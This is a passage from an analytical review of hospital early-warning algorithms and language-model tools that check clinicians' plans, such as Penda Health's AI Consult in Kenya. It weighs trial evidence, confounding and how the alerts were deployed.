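Kaiser introduced its programme at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Every hour, the software calculated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours, and it alerted the remote nurses when the risk reached 8%. Ward staff never saw the scores. The model caught 49% of deteriorating patients at that threshold, so ward staff still had to find the rest themselves.

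*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) compared patients who crossed the alert threshold after their hospital joined the alert program with patients who would have triggered an alert before it joined. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, age, time trends and other differences, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The estimated absolute reduction was 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 hospital stays with an alert.

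Several details make this more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. Deaths fell at all 19 hospitals. Before adjustment, deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days fell by the same 4.6 points, so the hospitals were not just sending dying patients elsewhere. Patients who triggered no alert died at about the same rate as before (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which suggests that attention to flagged patients did not harm the others.

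The reason more patients survived is much less clear. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or whether patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. Fewer patients died without a palliative care referral, but a referral doesn't explain why more patients were alive after a month. The researchers accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could have produced the result. Kaiser also kept improving its computing, record-keeping and workflows during the rollout.

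Geography and convenience mostly determined the order in which hospitals joined, and only the order of the first three was random. The analysis also counted patients with missing 30-day outcomes as alive. This may have made the programme look slightly better than it was, because every hospital had the programme by the study's last weeks, when there was least time to follow patients up.

Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits workflow and collaboration between staff as well as the software. Hospitals in the programme had rapid response nurses on duty day and night with no regular patients of their own. Covering one such post takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time nurses before allowing for holidays and sickness. Kaiser could also spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, including two pilot sites, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could do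 the same.

Sepsis Watch, which started in Duke University's emergency department in 2018, put the screening nurse inside the hospital. Rapid response nurses watched a dashboard of patients at risk of sepsis and called the emergency doctor about those who seemed to need treatment. This arrangement needs no remote centre, but the nurse still has to persuade a busy doctor by telephone, often about a patient she has not examined.

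### Alerts sent straight to the response team

The largest recent study of direct notification appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and others evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals. The software recalculated the index every 15 minutes and alerted the response team when it reached 60 out of 100, the start of the highest band. According to Becker's Hospital Review, managers chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor because they wanted to limit paperwork and avoid delays.

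RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths in hospital among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of their stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for risk, compared with 24% before it, so differences between the patients accounted for about a quarter of the apparent improvement. An 18% fall in the odds would lower the original death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%.

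After the change, there were 3.3 fewer deaths and 12.2 more stays with a call per 100 stays. If the additional calls accounted for the whole drop in deaths, the team prevented one death for about every 3.7 additional stays with a call, which would be an extraordinary success rate. Some patients who would have had a call anyway probably had it earlier, a benefit that the number of calls does not capture. Even so, other causes probably contributed to the drop. More than 60% of high-risk stays still had no call after the change.

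Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. This could mean that earlier examination prevents unnecessary transfers, as Pennic concludes, or that many of the extra visits changed nothing.

The timing of the rollout limits what anyone can conclude. RWJBarnabas began using the index at its main hospital in May 2023, tried it at three more later that year, and was using it throughout the system by March 2024. Hospitals that have not yet started show what would have happened without the new programme, so the analysis can allow for something like a bad winter that raises deaths everywhere. But most of these hospitals started close together, which left little time for that comparison, and none once every hospital had started.

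A staggered design also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of anything else that reaches a hospital at the same time. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team. The health system was also finishing its move to Epic's record software, which it expected to complete in October 2024. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a June 2024 item from AONL, an American association of nurse leaders, adds a sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. It reports a 20% fall in deaths over the previous two years. At most four hospitals had used the deterioration index before March 2024, so a good part of that fall must have had other causes or begun before the index arrived.

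The group of high-risk patients can also change. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 before the programme, and 231 die. Afterwards, newly trained nurses record vital signs more often and pick up brief abnormalities that bring another 200 less ill patients to the same score, and ten of them die. The death rate drops from 23% to 20%, although nobody's outcome has changed. Adjusting for severity would remove some of this effect, depending on how well the recorded data capture how ill each patient was. Counting only deaths in hospital can also lower the rate, because a patient who goes to a hospice after an early conversation about dying counts as a survivor.

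A randomised trial of alerts sent to a response team had less encouraging results. According to Escobar and colleagues, Kollef and others found in 2014 that the alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or admissions to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a moderate benefit. Its results still justify caution about an index that was slightly less accurate than a free points score in a comparison by Edelson and colleagues.

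### Making the nurse's worry visible

Showing scores to the bedside team requires no new staff. The best result for this approach comes from a system that measures nurses' behaviour. Nurses worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more about them, sometimes before the patient's blood pressure or pulse changes. Doctors may never notice this because they seldom have time to read the nursing record.

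CONCERN calculates a score from those habits. The model uses how often nurses record and comment on vital signs, when they give as-needed drugs or withhold scheduled ones, and the frequency and content of their notes, as Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. An extra pulse check at 2 am can therefore raise the score even if the pulse is normal. Every nurse and doctor on the team sees the same green, yellow or red icon and can open it to see the contributing factors.

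Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals either to show the icon or to continue usual care. Staff on the units with the icon had about half an hour's training. Nobody had to respond to the icon, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, possibly because doctors were moving patients sooner.

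NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% in the intervention group and 0.95% in the usual-care group, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. These rates are unadjusted, and the usual-care group included 12 intensive care units, compared with nine in the intervention group. Applying the adjusted result to the usual-care death rate gives about one death avoided for every 300 patients.

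The trial also counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, more than half of the reduction in deaths would remain, so this way of counting cannot easily explain the whole result.

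The effect of a second problem is harder to estimate. Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's outcomes occurred. If a red icon led a doctor to discuss resuscitation with a dying patient, who then declined it, the trial would not count that death in the icon group. The same patient on a usual-care unit might have died without such an order and been counted. Patients also moved between units, and the trial assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

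Other displays have not repeated CONCERN's success. Keim‐Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark led a randomised trial, published in 2026, of a display on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. The display showed how patients' predicted risk changed over time. Staff had plenty of training but did not have to act on what they saw. Across 10,422 visits, the display did not reduce deterioration or deaths. However, staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to be moved into them. Patients left the analysis when they were moved, which undermined the randomisation.

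The models may explain the difference between the two trials. CONCERN gives doctors information they often lack, while a display of heart and breathing data may repeat what a cardiology team already watches closely. Staff habits may also explain it. In an earlier study that Escobar and colleagues cite, nurses largely ignored alerts from an automated version of NEWS, and the alerts had no effect on deaths or admissions to intensive care.

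### Sepsis alerts with a prescribed response

A hospital can ask the bedside team to complete a structured assessment when an alert appears. The SCREEN trial tested this on wards at five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. Its alert used a simple rule and fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The assessment for nurses and doctors included prompts for tests, fluids and antibiotics. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which wards switched from silent to visible alerts at randomly assigned times.

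Critical Care Reviews gives the main result as a 15% lower risk of death in hospital by day 90 (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), but the raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. The benefit therefore depends on an estimate that about 3.7% of the patients with visible alerts would have died without them.

That is plausible. In a stepped-wedge trial, the visible alerts come mostly in the later months, and here those months fell during the pandemic. On wards with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had Covid-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the other patients, and more had weak immune systems. But the result now depends on how well a statistical model can adjust for the pandemic's effects.

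Whatever the true effect on deaths, most acknowledged alerts were followed by neither a lactate test nor intravenous fluids. Among patients who triggered a visible alert, nurses acknowledged it for 73% and doctors for 72%. Only 14% had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% of those whose alert stayed silent, and 14% received intravenous fluids, compared with 7%. A hospital that judged the pathway by acknowledgements would conclude that it was working well. Some of the patients who received neither step will not have needed them, since the rule also picks up people without sepsis.

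Visible alerts may also have caused harm. After adjustment, new kidney dialysis, infections with *Clostridioides difficile* (a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics) and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were more common with visible alerts, but patients needed drugs to support blood pressure less often. The pandemic could have distorted these results too, but more treatment isn't always better, and a trial of kidney-injury alerts found more deaths with the alerts at some of its hospitals.

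In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026), Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues studied digital sepsis alerts at four NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four after digital screening began. After the researchers adjusted for earlier trends and changes in the patients, only one trust had a statistically significant fall linked to the alert. In interviews, staff said the alerts worked better where an emergency outreach team was available at all hours and where the alert did not compete with several others. These conditions may explain why results differed between trusts, but four trusts are too few to test that.

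### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Stanford researchers used a regression discontinuity design to study an alert without randomly withholding it from patients. Patients who score just above the alert threshold are almost the same as those who score just below it, but only the higher scores trigger an alert. A sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert and how staff respond to it.

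The Stanford alert used the Epic Deterioration Index and went to both nurses and doctors, who then followed a joint workflow. This made sense in that setting because, according to the study's protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, nurses spent most of the day on one unit with a computer on wheels, while doctors moved between many units and read the record on mobile devices.

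In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients admitted to four units and included 963 in the main analysis. At the alert's score threshold, the alert reduced the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The benefit could be tiny or very large, since the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold and is weak evidence about those with much higher scores.

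Stanford counted rapid response calls as a bad outcome, whereas RWJBarnabas designed its alert to increase them. Each choice made sense for its hospital. If the ward team examines and treats a patient early, he may never need the response team. But the alert could also reduce calls without improving the patient's condition, simply because a doctor and nurse were already discussing him. The combined outcome in Gallo and colleagues' main analysis cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it does not include deaths.

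### A score without a response team

Many hospitals have no rapid response team to notify. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied three such hospitals in South Korea. They introduced DeepCARS, software that uses four routine vital signs to predict cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. Nurses and doctors saw its score beside the vital signs and were trained in how to respond, but the hospitals added no staff or compulsory steps.

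Across 164,761 admissions, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less common and deaths in hospital 15% less common after the software was introduced. Both differences were statistically significant. However, patients did not get intensive care treatment or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner after an alert, and nobody recorded whether staff had noticed the alerts.

The fall in deaths is also hard to attribute to the software because it is so large. After the software arrived, there were about 173 fewer deaths than expected, a 15% reduction, but only 1,240 admissions triggered an alert. If the alerts prevented all those deaths, they saved 14% of flagged patients, nearly four times the 3.8-point reduction in mortality at Kaiser, where each hospital had dedicated response nurses. The software also displayed scores below the alert threshold, which may have helped some patients. But by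 the same calculation there were only about 29 fewer cardiac arrests than expected, so most of the fall in deaths must have some other explanation.

Changes over time are one possible explanation. The main analysis did not adjust for calendar year, because the periods with and without the software barely overlapped between hospitals. A national disruption of Korean healthcare in 2024 fell almost entirely in one hospital's later period and may have changed which patients it admitted. When Kim and colleagues matched patients by hospital and year, deaths were still lower with the software, but the difference in arrests could easily have been due to chance. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS. Kim and colleagues call the findings supportive rather than confirmatory, which seems fair for the arrests but too strong for the deaths.

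### Fast responders and slow responders

Adams, Henry and others (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The software had flagged all of these patients before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours than among the rest.

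Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it compared quick responses with slower ones. The lower death rate is evidence about the software only if quick responses caused it, and they may not have. Doctors respond fastest when sepsis is obvious, as in a patient with a fever and an infected wound. They may hesitate over a frail patient with no fever and three other illnesses, who is more likely to die whatever they do.

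Suppose 100 patients have typical sepsis, of whom 10% will die, and another 100 have a confusing picture, of whom 20% will die. The speed of treatment makes no difference to either group. Doctors confirm the alert quickly for 80 of the typical patients and 40 of the confusing ones.

| | Typical | Confusing | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick confirmation | 80 | 40 | 16 of 120 | 13.3% |
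| Slow or no confirmation | 20 | 60 | 14 of 80 | 17.5% |

Quick confirmation appears to lower the death rate by 4.2 points, although it has no effect. Adams and others adjusted for many recorded differences between patients, which should remove part of this bias, but they could not adjust for what doctors saw at the bedside and did not record. Staffing can bias the comparison in the same way, because a ward with time to answer alerts also has more time for other care. The bias may run in the other direction if doctors treat the sickest patients immediately and never confirm the alert.

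A Korean trial of an AI cardiac-arrest alert has a more serious version of this problem. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* grouped 2,906 flagged patients by whether staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. Deaths were about a third lower among those who got a response. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had only that hour to get one. Patients who deteriorated too fast for staff to respond were counted in the no-response group, which makes responding look more effective than it was.

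*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a better test, a stepped-wedge randomised trial in Korea. The trial will group patients by when the software starts, so how quickly staff respond will not affect who counts as treated.

### What the model adds to the nurse

Almost every programme in these studies brought several changes at once, and the comparison group went without all of them.

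| Study | What came with the score |
|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses, response nurses with no other patients, training, palliative care and treatment protocols |
| RWJBarnabas | Messages to the response team, training, and other changes during the same years |
| CONCERN | An icon and brief training |
| SCREEN | Visible alerts and a structured assessment |
| Stanford | An alert and a joint nurse-doctor workflow |
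| DeepCARS in Korea | A displayed score and training |

Stanford's design does the most to isolate the alert's effect. The same trained staff cared for patients on both sides of the alert threshold, so differences in training or staffing cannot explain a jump in outcomes there. But the design cannot separate the benefit of the model's patient selection from the benefit of having a nurse and a doctor stop and think about any fairly sick patient. SCREEN ran the same rule silently in its comparison group, so we know who would have triggered an alert. Its visible alerts still came with the new assessment, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

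The distinction matters when a hospital decides what to buy. Suppose 20 of its 400 patients deteriorate each night, and one response nurse has time to examine ten people. If she chose them at random, she would find one deteriorating patient every other night on average. She might find three a night using a list ranked by a free points score, and four using one ranked by a machine-learning model. A hospital that introduced the nurse and the model together would credit the AI with all four patients, but the model would have added only one more than the free score.

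A trial could measure the model's effect by giving every ward the same response nurse and training, and randomly varying only the list she works from. A third group of wards with no response nurse would show how much her visits achieve. None of these studies made that comparison, so Kaiser's 16% reduction in deaths is evidence for the whole programme. A hospital that buys a similar model without the nurses has little reason to expect the same result.

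## Language models that check a clinician's plan

A language model can give advice on request, or it can check the clinician's plan as she writes it and flag whatever looks wrong. The best-studied example of the second kind is AI Consult, which Penda Health built for its 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. These are primary-care clinics, not hospitals. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship, see most of the patients on their own, so often nobody else can catch a mistake.

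### From a button to a background check

In version 1, which Penda launched in February 2024, GPT-4o commented on the notes so far only when the clinician clicked a button in the record and chose a type of feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports use at about 60%, presumably a later figure. Some clinicians used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. This saves time when they are right about the simple ones, but a clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to ask for feedback.

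In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used version 1 of the system. Even though the clinicians had asked for the advice, it led to no change in the notes in 62% of visits. The panel judged that 7.8% of the responses contained something harmful, most often an unsuitable drug, although follow-up found no patient who had been hurt. Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice. When their own first plan carried a risk, they used the advice to reduce that risk only 22% of the time.

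This looks like automation bias, but inertia may explain part of it. Most of the responses that caused major concern were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong drug that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who left the notes unchanged would count as following harmful advice in those cases, but as ignoring the advice when it was good.

Penda's own earlier audit of 100 visits had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, only about one in 3,000 such audits would find none by chance, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

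Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. The record has five key fields, for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. When the clinician types in one of them and then clicks elsewhere, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Its instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of when to use each colour.

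| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that she can open or leave |
| Red | Possible serious harm | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing |

Only red interrupts, and it is a soft stop. If the clinician changes the plan, the software checks it again.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, which the model could not have detected, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri thinks she would have sent the boy home without the alert.

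### Late advice, looping pop-ups and strict thresholds

In early tests, Penda ran the check when a patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to tell a mother that her child didn't need the antibiotic they had just discussed. Running the check when the clinician leaves a field in the record delivers the advice earlier. The advice still comes too late if the clinician writes the notes after the patient has gone, as some at Penda did until managers coached them to write during the visit.

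The new trigger created a loop of alerts. When a clinician clicked to acknowledge a red alert about an earlier field while still writing her notes, the software treated the click as leaving the notes field. It then sent the half-written notes to the model, which flagged them as incomplete and returned another red alert. Engineers broke the loop by no longer counting an acknowledgement as a trigger.

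AI Consult's alert threshold is a written instruction, not a number like a risk score's, so Penda adjusts it by rewriting the definitions and examples. At first the model returned too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required far more detailed notes than Penda's clinicians normally write, so Penda relaxed the instruction. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Penda also added the green tick during testing because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert appeared.

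Penda preferred GPT-4o to reasoning models because it was faster. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better on hard medical questions but take longer. In the first study of version 2, clinicians received about 155,000 responses over 20,600 visits, or seven to eight per visit. If each response had taken 30 seconds, the clinician might have finished the next field, or told the patient the plan, before the objection appeared.

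Even GPT-4o slowed down badly once many clinicians were using it at the same time. Penda had not seen this in testing and discovered it only by watching clinicians at work. After engineers rewrote the code, the average response took less than three seconds.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main results cover March onwards.

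| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The rates are high even with the tool, partly because a visit counted as having an error if what the clinician had written scored 1 or 2 out of 5.

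The study's main weakness is that physicians judged care from the notes. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who examines a child for dehydration but does not record it looks careless, and the tool would have reminded her to record it. If the tool led clinicians to record more of what they were already doing, the ratings would exaggerate its benefit to care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, though random disagreement tends to hide a real effect rather than create one.

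Patients did not report a clear benefit. Among those who answered a call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employs several of its authors. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on notes by using on-site physicians and laboratory tests to judge the care at two Nigerian clinics.

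Giving clinicians the tool was not enough to change their decisions. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference compatible with no effect. Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not. Penda then improved the software's reliability, appointed colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it.

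During that first month, an infant with low oxygen died after the model had returned several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet displaying reliably.

Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfy the check, since an extra line can turn red to green without changing the patient's care. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red and 21% where it was green. For tests, the error rates were almost the same, at 29% for red and 31% for green. Raters also found a treatment error in a third of visits where the treatment had a green tick, so the tick is poor evidence that a plan is sound.

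### Treatment failure in the randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured patient outcomes in a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2. The trial enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio, however, favoured AI (0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

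The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, on the other side of 1. The two figures can disagree because the groups' patients came from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment failure whoever sees them, a group with more of those patients starts at a disadvantage. An invented example with two clinics reproduces the trial's percentages:

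| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 52 of 1,300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 27 of 2,700 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 79 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

AI lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the AI group has a higher rate overall because most of its patients attended clinic A. The trial's adjusted analysis allowed for differences between clinics and between individual officers, so one busy officer with many failures could not dominate the result as easily as in the raw totals. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison because the clinics were split so unevenly, but it is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

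NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This figure could mislead readers, because more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the comparison group. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

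The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Detecting a 23% relative fall from 2% would take roughly 26,000 patients, and more after accounting for each officer treating many of them. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people, but he was probably referring to rarer outcomes, such as hospital admission and death.

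A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the AI group again did better on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Specific actions changed much less. Of the patients with a high fever whose treatment the researchers examined, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without it. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. These subgroups are small, but they suggest that some of the improvement was in the notes rather than the care. But spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

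The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. Version 1 had been available at every clinic in 2024, so many officers in the control group had probably learned from the model. In the first study, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they had begun to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

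### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, what the officers did about them, and whether those decisions were justified.

| Question | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
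| Was the officer's decision justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The advice was mostly or definitely sound in 91.8% of alerts, but officers fully followed only 19.5%. The panel thought only 28.4% of the officers' decisions were justified.

Outright refusal cannot be the main reason. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, officers followed at least some of the advice in the other 484 unjustified decisions. They followed all of it only 195 times, so at least 289 of the 573 partial responses, about half, must also have been unjustified. An officer might, for example, stop an unnecessary antibiotic as advised but not arrange the recommended follow-up. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, adapting the AI's recommendation sometimes improved it, but the recommendations in that experiment were often poor.

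The panel may have been too harsh. It worked from the record, but the officer may have known that the patient could not afford a test. Reviewers who think the advice is sound are also likely to see any departure from it as a mistake. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of them trigger a red alert, and 4.2% of those alerts give unsafe or inappropriate advice, the officer should reject the advice in nearly 6,000 visits a year. A hospital that rewarded clinicians only for clearing red alerts would discourage them from rejecting such advice.

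### Hospital studies of prescriptions and diagnoses

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials using real patient data. Most of the hospital evidence on models that check a clinician's plan comes from past records and written cases.

The most encouraging result is for prescriptions. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model running on a Shanghai hospital's own server. For each drug, the software looked up the official package insert and copied the relevant parts into the model's instructions. This cut the share of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. Two junior pharmacists then reviewed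 213 past outpatient prescriptions, 62 of which senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate.

| Reviewer | Inappropriate prescriptions found | False alarms among 151 appropriate prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 | 9 |
| Model alone | 62 of 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 of 62 | 5 |

The pharmacists rejected at least ten of the model's 15 false alarms and only one of its correct ones. Few of the experiments with doctors produced such a good balance between accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. One reason may be that each alarm came with the supporting passage from the package insert, which a pharmacist could check against the prescription in seconds. Average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1, not counting the model's processing time, because the researchers had run it in advance.

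The task also suited the model, because most of the errors were drugs that did not match the recorded diagnosis and the sample contained no significant drug interactions. Scores were much lower on the harder material in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, which used 91 prescribing errors in written cases from 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with a model did better than either alone, but was only 61% accurate. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone.

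Most studies of diagnosis have compared models with doctors instead of having one check the other. *Performance evaluation of large language models* used the records of 154 emergency patients at a Chinese university hospital. The three best models got the main diagnosis right in 86% to 90% of cases, compared with 77.5% for junior doctors. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a model also outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning. The researchers now want prospective trials.

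*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a more accurate model is not always a better checker, because a checker must also make different mistakes from the clinician. The Shanghai model made different mistakes from the pharmacists, and it found all 28 of the inappropriate prescriptions they had missed on their own. A model that reads a doctor's notes has a harder job, because it cannot notice a symptom the doctor never asked about. In three of the 12 safety incidents Penda recorded during its first study, AI Consult could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

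### Using Penda's experience on a ward

The design failures are likely to recur in hospitals because they come from how people use a computer record. The timing problem may be worse on a ward, where the check, like a drug warning, would often appear when a junior doctor is typing in a consultant's decision that the patient has already heard. The hospital could have the junior doctor enter orders during the round, or send any objection to the consultant.

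Speed matters less for some hospital decisions. A drug warning must appear within seconds of the order, but a review of all a patient's medicines before discharge could run overnight. The hospital could then use a slower, more capable model than the one Penda used, and a pharmacist could read the results in the morning, much as in Shanghai.

Models will probably misjudge context in hospitals too. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a model on the records of 277 English patients. It failed mainly because it reasoned poorly about context, rather than because it lacked knowledge of drugs. For instance, it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient. At Penda, version 1 treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.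 It also read "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". Every hospital has abbreviations and local habits that could cause similar mistakes.

The size of the benefit is much less likely to transfer. Penda's clinicians work alone and made many errors by the raters' standard, whereas a senior doctor and a pharmacist may already have checked a hospital prescription. In Shanghai, 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate, and 81% of the model's objections were correct. If only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, about a third of the same model's objections would be correct, and staff might soon ignore them.

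Trials in hospitals can need fewer patients because bad outcomes are more common there. To detect a 23% relative reduction in an outcome that affects 10% of patients, a trial would need about 5,000 patients before allowing for clustering, compared with 26,000 at Penda's failure rate of 2%.

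## How poor integration harms patients

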